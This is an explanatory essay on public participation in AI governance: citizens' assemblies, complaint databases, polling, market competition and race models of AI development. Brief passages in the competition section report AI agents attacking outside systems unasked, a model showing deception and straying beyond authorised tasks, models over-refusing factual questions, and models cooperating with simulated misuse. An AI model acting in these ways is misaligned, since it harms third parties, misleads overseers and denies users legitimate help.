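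Other critics care more about who can object to a rule than about who took part in writing it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that people's ability to contest power effectively does more to make it acceptable than their consent does. On this view, a sample of 1,000 people can't agree to a rule on behalf of someone whom it later harms. If a chatbot keeps refusing to answer a person's questions about an abortion or an asylum claim, that person should be able to challenge the rule, receive reasons and have the rule changed if the challenge succeeds.

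Developers can answer that people already have ways to object, such as rating a response, complaining through a feedback form or moving to a competitor, and that a published constitution helps them tell an intended refusal from a mistake. Developers also have good reasons not to offer a full hearing for each refusal, because no company could hear everyone who dislikes one of billions of responses, and people who want help with a weapon would use appeals to search for gaps in the safeguards. But a user who rates a response gets no reasons and no promise of change, and can't discover from the rating that thousands of others have had the same problem.

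### Reporting problems together after release

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), by Jessica Dai and colleagues, proposes a shared database to which people could send reports when they think an AI system has treated them badly. Analysts would look for patterns in the reports, so that the public could help decide which problems deserve attention after a model is in use. People would report problems they had experienced, whereas in a consultation before release they have to imagine what might go wrong.

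The hospital model that marks Spanish messages about chest pain as routine shows how this could work. One patient who waits three days for a reply may blame a busy nurse. But suppose 10% of messages are in Spanish, and 12 of the first 30 complaints about delays come from people who wrote in Spanish. If the model treated both languages alike and everyone were equally likely to complain, only about three of those complaints would be expected to come from Spanish writers. The probability of 12 or more by chance would be about 1 in 65,000, so the hospital would have good reason to investigate long before it could prove what had gone wrong.

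The analysis is harder in practice because someone who checks the database after every new complaint has many chances to find a false pattern, so the test must require stronger evidence than it would for a single check. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), Dai and another group of colleagues adapted statistical tests for repeated checks and tried them on data about mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects. The tests identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data that had originally revealed the harm.

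Groups also differ in how readily they complain. If Spanish-speaking patients distrust the hospital or find only an English form, the database may show no problem. Most of these patients wouldn't know that a model had read their messages, so they couldn't report it. An organised campaign could also flood the database with false reports, although moderators could reduce that risk by checking a sample of reports against the hospital's records.

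The reports' influence would depend on who runs the database. A developer running it could notice the pattern and fix the fault without telling the patients, or decide that the fault was too minor to fix. An independent database would at least let patients and journalists see the same pattern, but somebody would still need authority to demand an answer from the developer.

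## Citizens' assemblies and consultations run outside the companies

Governments and independent groups also ask the public about AI. Developers don't choose the questions in these consultations, and a public body may be able to turn the answers into law. The most demanding method is the citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lottery to resemble the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, published about half a year after ChatGPT launched, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed using citizens' assemblies to govern AI. Audrey Tang was then Taiwan's digital minister.

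### How an assembly works

A public body, usually a government or a local council, commissions a citizens' assembly, sets its question and says what it will do with the answer. Organisers post invitations to thousands of random addresses and pick the members by lottery from those who reply. Over several weekends, the members question expert witnesses, debate in small groups led by trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations. In a well-run process, the public body then replies to each recommendation and gives its reasons for any it rejects.

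Organisers add quotas to the lottery for characteristics such as age, gender and neighbourhood, because chance alone often leaves out small groups. If a minority makes up 3% of the population, each member drawn at random has a 97% chance of coming from outside it. The probability that a panel of 100 includes nobody from the minority is therefore 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. For a panel of 29, it is about 41%.

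Quotas also correct for differences in who volunteers. If 1,000 people volunteer for 100 places and only 40 of them are under 25, a simple draw would seat about four people from that age group. If the group makes up 10% of the population, a quota of ten would match its share and give each young volunteer a 25% chance of a place, against about 9% for everyone else. When organisers have to meet several quotas at once, they use software that searches for panels that meet them all while keeping individual chances as equal as possible.

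Organisers can balance a panel only on the traits they measure. People willing to spend three weekends on AI may be unusually worried or excited about it, even if their ages match the census. Some organisers therefore also ask volunteers for their opinion on the assembly's subject and balance the panel on that.

### What residents of one American county recommended

Snohomish County, near Seattle, has more than 870,000 residents, according to the public-management writers Barrett and Greene. HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* reports that the county council voted 3–1 in July 2025 to try a civic assembly. Journalists then revealed that officials in Everett, the county's largest city, had been experimenting with ChatGPT, and two council members suggested AI as the assembly's subject. The organiser, Civic Genius, knew of no earlier civic assembly on AI.

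Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that it also hand-delivered about 250 to social service organisations and care providers, so that people without a permanent address had a chance to take part. Members received $500 each and free childcare. The League says that 40 residents began work in May 2026, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29. If 11 people dropped out, the quotas no longer guaranteed a balanced panel.

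The council considered how the county should use AI in its own services. Members learned that the county already used Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read number plates, and a tool called Cora that helps 911 operators decide what to ask. In one exercise, they acted out an emergency call in which an AI operator failed to detect that the caller was having a heart attack. One group proposed that the county stop using any system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15% of the time, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%.

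Of more than 50 recommendations, 35 reached the 80% support needed to pass (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). The members wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, and residents to have legal recourse if their data leaks. They also asked for a permanent oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would classify each system by risk and plan its audits.

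A proposal that the county use AI to help employees, not to replace whole departments or types of job, got 79%, just short of the 80% threshold. If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes and needed one more. The high threshold stops a narrow majority from speaking for everyone, but it also keeps divisive subjects such as jobs off the main list. The final report still recorded proposals that got between 50% and 80%, so the council could see how close this one came.

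Members presented the report on 8 July, and the council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). The council had promised to receive and respond to the recommendations, but had not committed to adopting any. Councilmember Jared Mead expected to amend some and reject others, and said he would be disappointed if the council just filed them away. The county does not appear to have passed any law based on the report by early December 2026, but five months is not long to draft one, so the assembly may still have an effect.

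Even if the council adopted every recommendation, they would apply only to the county's own use of AI. The county can stop paying for Copilot, but it can't tell Microsoft or OpenAI how much risk of catastrophe to accept. The assembly is good evidence that people with very different views of AI can agree on detailed rules, but much weaker evidence about whether such rules can bind a developer.

### National panels in Canada and Belgium

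Canada has held citizens' assemblies on online speech, a subject closer to the power of technology companies. The Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression recommended a regulator for digital services, an ombudsperson's office to help users, and transparency about decisions made by algorithms, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. In February 2024 the Canadian government introduced a bill that would have created a digital safety commission and an ombudsperson, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Expert advisers had also called for a new regulator, so it is hard to tell how much the assemblies influenced the bill.

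During its 2024 presidency of the Council of the European Union, Belgium convened a panel of 60 residents, chosen by lottery, to write recommendations on the future of AI in the EU. They met over three weekends between February and April. The European Parliament approved the AI Act, the main EU law on the subject, in March, before the panel had finished. The panel was too late to change the Act, but it could still influence how officials applied it or what they did next.

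### What the opinion polls show

Far more people have answered polls about AI than have sat in assemblies. A 2026 Wall Street Journal poll found that 57% of Americans want immediate federal regulation and 63% want a pause. A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in late September 2026 found that 86% want independent safety standards even if these slow development. These figures appear often in arguments for regulation, and Austin cites all three as evidence that officials have substituted their own preferences for the public's.

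The five polls collected in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) used different questions about the pace of AI, so comparing them can indicate how much such figures depend on wording.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | What respondents could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | The use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly |
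| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Companies should stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64% too fast |
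| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 71% too quickly |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls took place about a week apart and offered similar choices, but 55% of respondents in the CBS poll wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 77% in the Quinnipiac poll. Sampling error would explain a gap of only about four points. The pollsters may have reached different kinds of people, but the most likely cause is that Quinnipiac gave a reason to stop or slow down, the need to evaluate safety, but no reason to carry on. A question that mentioned competition with China or delays to new medicines might have increased support for carrying on.

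The 63% support for a pause also doesn't show how many people want developers to stop training models, because the item, as Austin reports it, covers both AI development and the construction of data centres. Someone who likes chatbots but fears that a new data centre will raise local electricity bills could support it. Support also depends on the options offered. Only 30% chose Quinnipiac's "stop" option, which is close to a pause, when they could choose "slow down" instead.

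Quinnipiac's question about independent standards does mention slower development as a drawback, but 77% of respondents in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway. Most of them probably saw slower development as a benefit, so the 86% support for standards is weak evidence of what they would give up for safety. The 57% support for immediate regulation is similarly hard to apply, because a person can favour regulation without having a view on whether it should mean incident reports, audits or permits.

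All five polls still found a majority worried about the pace of AI or in favour of slowing it. Republicans were less worried than Democrats, but in three of the four polls that published results by party, most Republicans also said AI was moving too fast. A politician could reasonably conclude that the public wants more caution, but Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polling "can do only so much" to settle what kind of regulation people want and who should carry it out.

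An assembly can take up those questions because its members, unlike people answering a poll, have time to learn what each option involves. Hillary Moralez joined the Snohomish assembly hoping to stop the county from using AI at all. She left still wary, but had learned that AI could help with services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who had wanted the county to make the most of AI, came to give more weight to its social effects.

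An assembly is a poor way to measure what the public currently thinks. A random sample of 29 people has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, compared with 3.5 in the Quinnipiac poll, and its members no longer resemble the public after about 40 hours of studying AI. The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative polling tries to combine assemblies and polls by surveying a larger sample before and after discussion. The results show how opinions moved, but not whether the organisers supplied fair information.

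### Proposals for a global assembly

Frontier models affect people everywhere, and Landemore proposes a worldwide process of deliberation in three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the one before. The first would be her mass consultation through the companies' chatbots, with AI models turning the answers into an interim draft within months. The results could show where regions disagree. For example, many people in Western countries might put individual privacy first, while many in Africa and India might care more about development and national control of data.

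In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI models facilitating. They could replace its recommendations and correct the reasons the models had given. The third tier would consist of local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, and would end in a global assembly with power to ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. Landemore wants the United Nations to convene that final stage, so that a process the companies started does not remain under their control.

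The draft comes before the global assembly because it is uncertain how much time there is. If AI advances as fast as some forecasters expect, the world would at least have the first draft. But a provisional text could become permanent. Companies could train models on it and governments could cite it, and by the time the assembly met, few powerful people might want to reopen it.

No court could enforce the result. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades as governments and campaigners invoked it, though she admits that many countries violate it every day. She adds that countries or companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable supplies of chips. Those penalties would need support from the governments that control the supplies, including the United States. The threat would be weakest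 against the United States, whose cooperation is among the most important, because the White House has rejected calls to slow down.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that companies and governments would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same. That trust requires verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. Embedded evaluators such as METR could supply some of the verification, but the companies engage these evaluators and write the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to rely on them. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

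Ordinary people would bring independence to this role, but they couldn't inspect a training run themselves, so they would need technical evaluators to tell them what a company was doing. A government that distrusted the evaluators might distrust the assembly for the same reason. An assembly seems better suited to judging what pace and risk people should accept. Independence would also be hard to secure, since members from China and other authoritarian countries might fear punishment for contradicting their governments.

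A global assembly is at least feasible. In 2021 organisers used a lottery to bring together 100 people from around the world for online meetings on climate change. They presented the participants' declaration at the COP26 summit, where negotiators had no duty to respond to it.

Citizens' Track on AI campaigns to give citizens' assemblies a regular place in international talks, especially the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other groups discuss the subject. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026 and later that month published recommendations for the next dialogue. In September it held workshops on a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and groups from India, Uganda and Latin America. Even if the campaign fully succeeded, citizens would gain a voice in a forum that can advise but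 cannot make binding rules.

Another proposal relies on the US government's power as a customer. A council would write model constitutions to guide federal agencies when they buy AI systems. Because large government contracts are valuable, this could influence developers without a law regulating every model. Presidents have already used purchasing this way. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality.

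That order also shows the danger of presidential control. If a president could choose the council's members or ignore its text, the constitutions would reflect the president's preferences while appearing more democratic. A council drawn by lottery, with a right to a reasoned reply, would be harder to capture. It might still influence only the software the government uses, because a developer could sell agencies one version of a model and everyone else another.

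### Must everyone else defer to a few?

The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes the most fundamental objection to assemblies in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). People usually recommend assemblies because the members resemble the public and because deliberation improves their opinions. Lafont points out that the second can undermine the first, since members' opinions may move away from those of people who did not take part as they learn more. If the assembly's decision is binding, everyone else has to obey conclusions they had no part in reaching and may have good reasons to reject, which Lafont calls blind deference.

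Citizens also defer to elected legislators, who know more than they do about most bills. But voters can choose a candidate whose aims they share and remove one who disappoints them, while residents of Snohomish County could not vote out a member of its assembly. A defender might answer that every resident had an equal chance of a seat, as Landemore has argued in her work on democratic theory. An equal chance makes the lottery fair, but it does not give a say to residents who aren't selected, and very few would be. If the county held an assembly of 29 every year, a resident would have roughly a 1 in 500 chance of serving during 60 years of adult life.

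Lafont's objection has much less force against an assembly that only advises. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens chosen to resemble the electorate, chaired by a judge, recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee studied the report, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum by about two to one. A later assembly, on gender equality, led to two referendums on family and care, and in March 2024 voters rejected both proposals by large margins. The government had altered the wording the citizens recommended, so the results don't clearly show what voters thought of the assembly's work, but they show that the rest of the public kept the final decision. Lafont accepts assemblies that prompt public debate or challenge decisions already made.

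Supporters could also reply that people already defer to AI executives, who are less representative than any assembly chosen by lottery. This is a fair argument for preferring an assembly's judgement to Altman's when the company would otherwise decide, but it doesn't show that the assembly has authority over everyone else. To have that authority, it would need a legislature or the voters to adopt its conclusions or give it the task.

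The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on lotteries and deliberation, and argues for more attention to lasting democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. The members of the Snohomish assembly swapped phone numbers and went home in June, whereas a union or campaign group could have pressed the council every month since then.

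### Who sets the agenda, and how fast can an assembly act?

Organisers can influence an assembly by choosing the question, the witnesses and what counts as off topic. Civic Genius's director, Jillian Youngblood, told HeraldNet that members would start with a blank page. But Jessica Rhodes, a member who wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, complained that facilitators kept steering the group back to the official question. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to put them in an appendix.

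Civic Genius had some reason to keep to the question, since the council could act only on what the county controlled. The choice of witnesses is harder to defend. Members were writing rules for county employees, yet they heard from professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from any county employee. The county executive's office kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, but it could have done that just as well by letting members question staff in public.

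An outside evaluation might show whether such choices affected the recommendations. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* announced that FIDE North America, a group that promotes citizens' assemblies, would advise on the design and evaluate the process. An evaluator that had not helped with the design would be more convincing.

Ostbelgien, the small German-speaking region of Belgium, has gone further towards solving the problem. Since 2019 a permanent council of citizens chosen by lottery has picked the subjects for the region's assemblies. The regional parliament must debate the assemblies' recommendations and explain any it rejects. A similar council for AI could have decided whether data centres were on topic.

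A standing council would also save time. Snohomish County took about a year to get from the vote to hold an assembly to the final report, and developers release several new models in a year. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 essay, argues that assemblies should decide what a society values and how much risk it will bear, because those questions benefit from slow discussion, but should not diagnose urgent technical faults. For instance, an assembly could decide in advance that a company must suspend a model if it breaks into an outside system, and a regulator could then apply that rule within hours. This division of work is less effective when a new ability raises a question that nobody had foreseen.

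### Institutions that collect opinions without acting on them

Most assemblies only advise, so officials can reject their proposals. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter" to parliament, a referendum or the regulators. The 150 members produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, and the government weakened or dropped many others. When the members met again in 2021, they rated how far the government had taken up their proposals at an average of 3.3 out of 10. The convention did lead to a climate law, though a much less ambitious one than its members wanted.

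Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that this kind of result doesn't require bad faith. Public agencies have to document participation, so they record what fits their forms, such as attendance, comments and concerns about data. Demands that a system not exist fit badly and tend to disappear or become one preference among many. They call this the legibility trap. Their study covered 22 documents on three American cases, none of them a citizens' assembly.

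In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials use an algorithm to score the risk that a child is being maltreated. The county described community engagement as a priority and counted six meetings on the project. It listed staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge as stakeholders. None of the documents show that parents whose records fed the algorithm took part, and the official ones don't mention those parents' objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting.

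Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without the city council's approval, and residents later campaigned against it at several council hearings. In 2020 the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities banned it. A council member answered that crime victims wanted every available tool, and the council extended the contract. A 2021 ordinance then required a hearing and a vote before the police could adopt new surveillance technology, except in emergencies, which the police could define themselves.

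Oakland, California, gave its residents more power over surveillance technology. The city council may approve it only after considering a privacy commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions: a power to refuse that predated any consultation, an oversight body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the agency, and yearly reviews. Campaigners won these through years of political organising, which supports the Knight First Amendment Institute's case for lasting groups.

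Three chosen cases can illustrate this pattern but can't show how common it is. The method also relies on official papers, so it may miss officials who changed their minds without writing it down. And most Detroit council members heard the objections and disagreed with them, which is a simpler explanation for the contract's extension than the design of the city's records. The comparison with Oakland is still useful because the law there required the council to weigh the public's advice before acting.

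Parts of the Snohomish assembly fit the legibility trap. When members saw the list of AI tools already in use, one asked why they were there at all. Moralez concluded that stopping the county's use of AI was "completely not an option", but the assembly had been asked how the county *should* use AI, which partly settled the matter before she arrived. The environmental demands went into an appendix, which Pandey and Saxena treat as a sign that an institution sees a contribution as peripheral. But the members also proposed a permanent oversight board, which could give residents continuing influence if the council gives it real powers.

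Oakland's experience suggests that such a board would need staff and a legal right to records. The city's privacy commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit later accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had requested. A citizens' body overseeing a frontier developer would need both even more, because the company has far more information to withhold and far more money to spend on lawyers.

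## Competition and coordination among developers

Competition could discipline developers without a regulator. If customers and employees can move to a more careful company, a careless one loses money and talent until it improves. Competition also prevents any one executive from deciding what every chatbot may say. But many people affected by AI are not customers, and competing to build the most capable model gives every developer a reason to hurry.

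### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation serves them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers can learn from exit that something is wrong, but they usually need voice to learn what it is.

Easy exit can also weaken voice, the pressure customers exert by complaining. Nigeria's state railway served its customers badly even though lorries competed with it. The merchants who cared most about good service sent their goods by road, so the railway lost the customers most likely to demand better, and public money covered its losses. Hirschman also warned that firms with the same fault may just swap dissatisfied customers. Someone who leaves ChatGPT because it invents facts, then finds that Claude and Gemini do too, has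 put little pressure on any of the developers to fix the problem.

Researchers have more power than most customers because few people can do their work. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Leaving publicized the warning but also removed a critic from inside the company. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have jointly asked Washington to back an international slowdown while remaining in their jobs.

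Complaints from staff achieve little if managers can ignore them. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI had disregarded employees' security concerns months earlier.

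Rival developers have the expertise to find one another's failures and a commercial motive to publicise them. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models cooperated too readily with simulated misuse, and OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. These criticisms were useful, but both companies had agreed to the tests, which covered no unreleased models. Developers that share a weakness also have reason to criticise each other less harshly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Hugging Face attack as grounds for a slowdown but said it would be a mistake to dismiss it as one company's failure, since similar incidents had happened at Anthropic.

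Cancelling a ChatGPT subscription would not have protected Hugging Face from the attack on it. A patient whose hospital sorts messages with a model, or a job applicant whose letter an employer screens with one, depends on the hospital or employer to switch models. The hospital might switch for the patient's sake, but it will also consider price and convenience, and it may never notice the harm. These people need a regulator or a court, and OpenAI already faces a class-action lawsuit in California over the Hugging Face attack.

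### How much choice customers have

The market for the best models is concentrated. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated at the end of 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on direct access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares. These three firms alone bring the total to 2,770, and American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

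The same estimates show that customers can leave, since OpenAI's share was about 50% in 2023 and fell by nearly half in two years. A new company would find it much harder to join the leaders. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. In March 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked the US government to use antitrust law to stop a few technology companies from consolidating AI development.

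Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give customers another way to leave a developer. The best of them are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. Amazon released an American one, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. The Rundown AI reported that in Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85%. A business whose tasks Ergo can complete can credibly threaten to leave Anthropic.

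Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot change its rules or take it away from them. Open weights therefore protect users from a developer's arbitrary decisions, but they also let anyone remove the safeguards, which increases the number of people who can misuse the model against others. If the developer later discovers a danger, it cannot recall the copies.

Governments can also pay for alternatives. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model with documented training data and methods. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion words and word fragments. Training took roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold for a frontier model in American state laws. A public model like Apertus has a better claim to authorisation than Claude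 or ChatGPT because elected representatives control the budgets of the institutions that built it. Apertus gives people an alternative for everyday tasks, but a government would have to spend far more to put pressure on frontier developers.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that competition can make the whole industry safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top". In his account, a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and its rivals copy the practice because it helps the company win recruits, customers and good publicity. He says the term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

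Amodei's main example is recruitment. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have told them. In Hirschman's terms, the candidates combine exit with voice, because they turn a company down and tell it why.

The evidence is mostly Amodei's own experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Some public events support him. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within nine months. When Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, Altman made the same pledge within hours. But publishing a framework or hosting an evaluator costs a company little compared with delaying a profitable model.

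Amodei also acknowledges that commercial competition drives a "race to the bottom", and that his strategy contributes to it. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed for competitive pressure in its own framework, saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

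### Two tests in 2026

In its 2023 framework, Anthropic committed to pause training more capable models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and introduced the regular risk reports that METR has since reviewed.

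Kaplan's reasoning is coherent. If the most careful developer stops, the others continue, and the next dangerous model may come from a company with weaker safeguards. But every developer can make the same argument about the rest. The decision is also strong evidence against relying on the race to the top for promises that put a developer at a competitive disadvantage, because Anthropic was the strategy's main advocate and the company best placed to show that it worked. The Next Web reported that a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the change and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

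By contrast, OpenAI shelved its flagship model GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, even though it was behind Anthropic at the time and had planned to release the model in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters, The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

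Customers cannot have forced OpenAI to shelve the model by leaving, because they had never used it. OpenAI may have feared for its reputation after the Hugging Face attack or for its position in court, or it may simply have followed its own rules. The commercial loss was limited, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on 29 September, a day after news of the shelving, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

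The timing of the two decisions suggests that developers show more restraint when they expect it from others. Anthropic gave up its promise when no major rival was offering to slow down, while OpenAI held back a model two weeks after the heads of several rivals endorsed a slower pace. Two cases can't establish the pattern, especially since the Hugging Face attack happened between them.

### How a race affects safety

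Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and the winner takes the whole prize. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

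A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and that every team chooses the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/*μ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *es*, so the expected gain is *esd*/*μ*. The cut also adds *d* to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *d*/*n*. In equilibrium the expected gain and loss are equal, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), or 1 if that exceeds 1. When *s* is below 1, doubling the number of teams halves *s*.

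If every team can see every capability, the leader has to worry only about the team in second place. A runner-up that trails by *Δ* can stay behind and expect *s*(1 − *e*), or cut its safety just enough to win and expect about *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is the better choice if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses no more safety than that. In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability and chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), again up to a maximum of 1.

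The table gives the resulting probability of disaster when enmity is 0.5. A higher *μ* means skill matters more relative to what a team can gain by cutting corners.

| What teams know | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Four teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 3 | Four teams, *μ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 68% | 8% | 10% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 61% | 16% | 28% |

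Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and have very little enmity (*e*). With *μ* at 1, a third team reduces the danger slightly if *e* is below one seventh, because the best of three teams is likely to be stronger than the best of two and so can take more care.

In the model, development is always safest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. When teams already know their own skill, learning about their rivals can increase or reduce safety, depending on how much skill matters. If it matters a great deal, a highly skilled team that cannot see its rivals can be careful, but it cuts safety if it sees one close behind. If skill matters less, teams that cannot see one another cut safety in case a rival is close, and a leader that can see it has a clear lead can slow down.

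In the model, the danger comes from news about rivals' capabilities, which complicates the case for disclosure. This gives some support to Anthropic's refusal to publish the details of how AI speeds up its research, although developers already learn a good deal about one another from public benchmarks. The model does not justify hiding incidents or weak safeguards.

Unlike the teams in the model, real developers release one AI system after another and can share the market, which should reduce the pressure to finish first. But any developer can cause a disaster, not only the winner, so a careless company in fifth place may matter more than it does in the model. Armstrong and colleagues also left out laws, customers and reputations. Their result still counts against the idea that adding competitors must make AI safer, and it suggests reducing enmity as well as the number of teams. For example,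 OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead.

### Pacing as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang think developers' problem is mainly one of trust. They compare it to the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag and eat well for days if they all hold their positions, but the stag escapes if any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. The stag stands for a frontier that advances slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare for the lead that one developer can gain by racing.

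Suppose five developers each choose whether to pace their work or race. A developer that races receives 3 whatever the others do. One that paces receives 4 if all the others pace too, and 0 if any of them races. If a developer believes its rivals will all pace with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* from pacing and 3 from racing, so it should pace only if *p* is at least 75%.

This condition is hard to meet with four rivals. If they decide independently and are equally likely to pace, the developer must be about 93% confident that each will do so, because 0.93 to the fourth power is about 0.75. At 90% confidence in each, the chance that all four will pace is only 66%. Pacing is then worth about 2.6 on average, so the developer races, although it would prefer that everyone paced. Adding four Chinese developers would raise the required confidence in each rival to more than 96%.

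A common rule with inspections would help because the rivals' decisions would no longer be independent. A developer that was 75% sure everyone would follow the rule could pace its development without judging each competitor separately. Landemore and Tang would have evaluators carry out the inspections and their proposed global assembly witness them.

Trust would not be enough to make developers slow down in a prisoner's dilemma. If a developer received a payoff of 5 instead of 3 for racing while everyone else slowed down, it would do better by racing whatever it believed about the others. Only a penalty or a change in what it wants could make it slow down. Landemore and Tang reject this description because they think that even the leading company would gain more from a joint slowdown than from a brief lead that could end in disaster for all.

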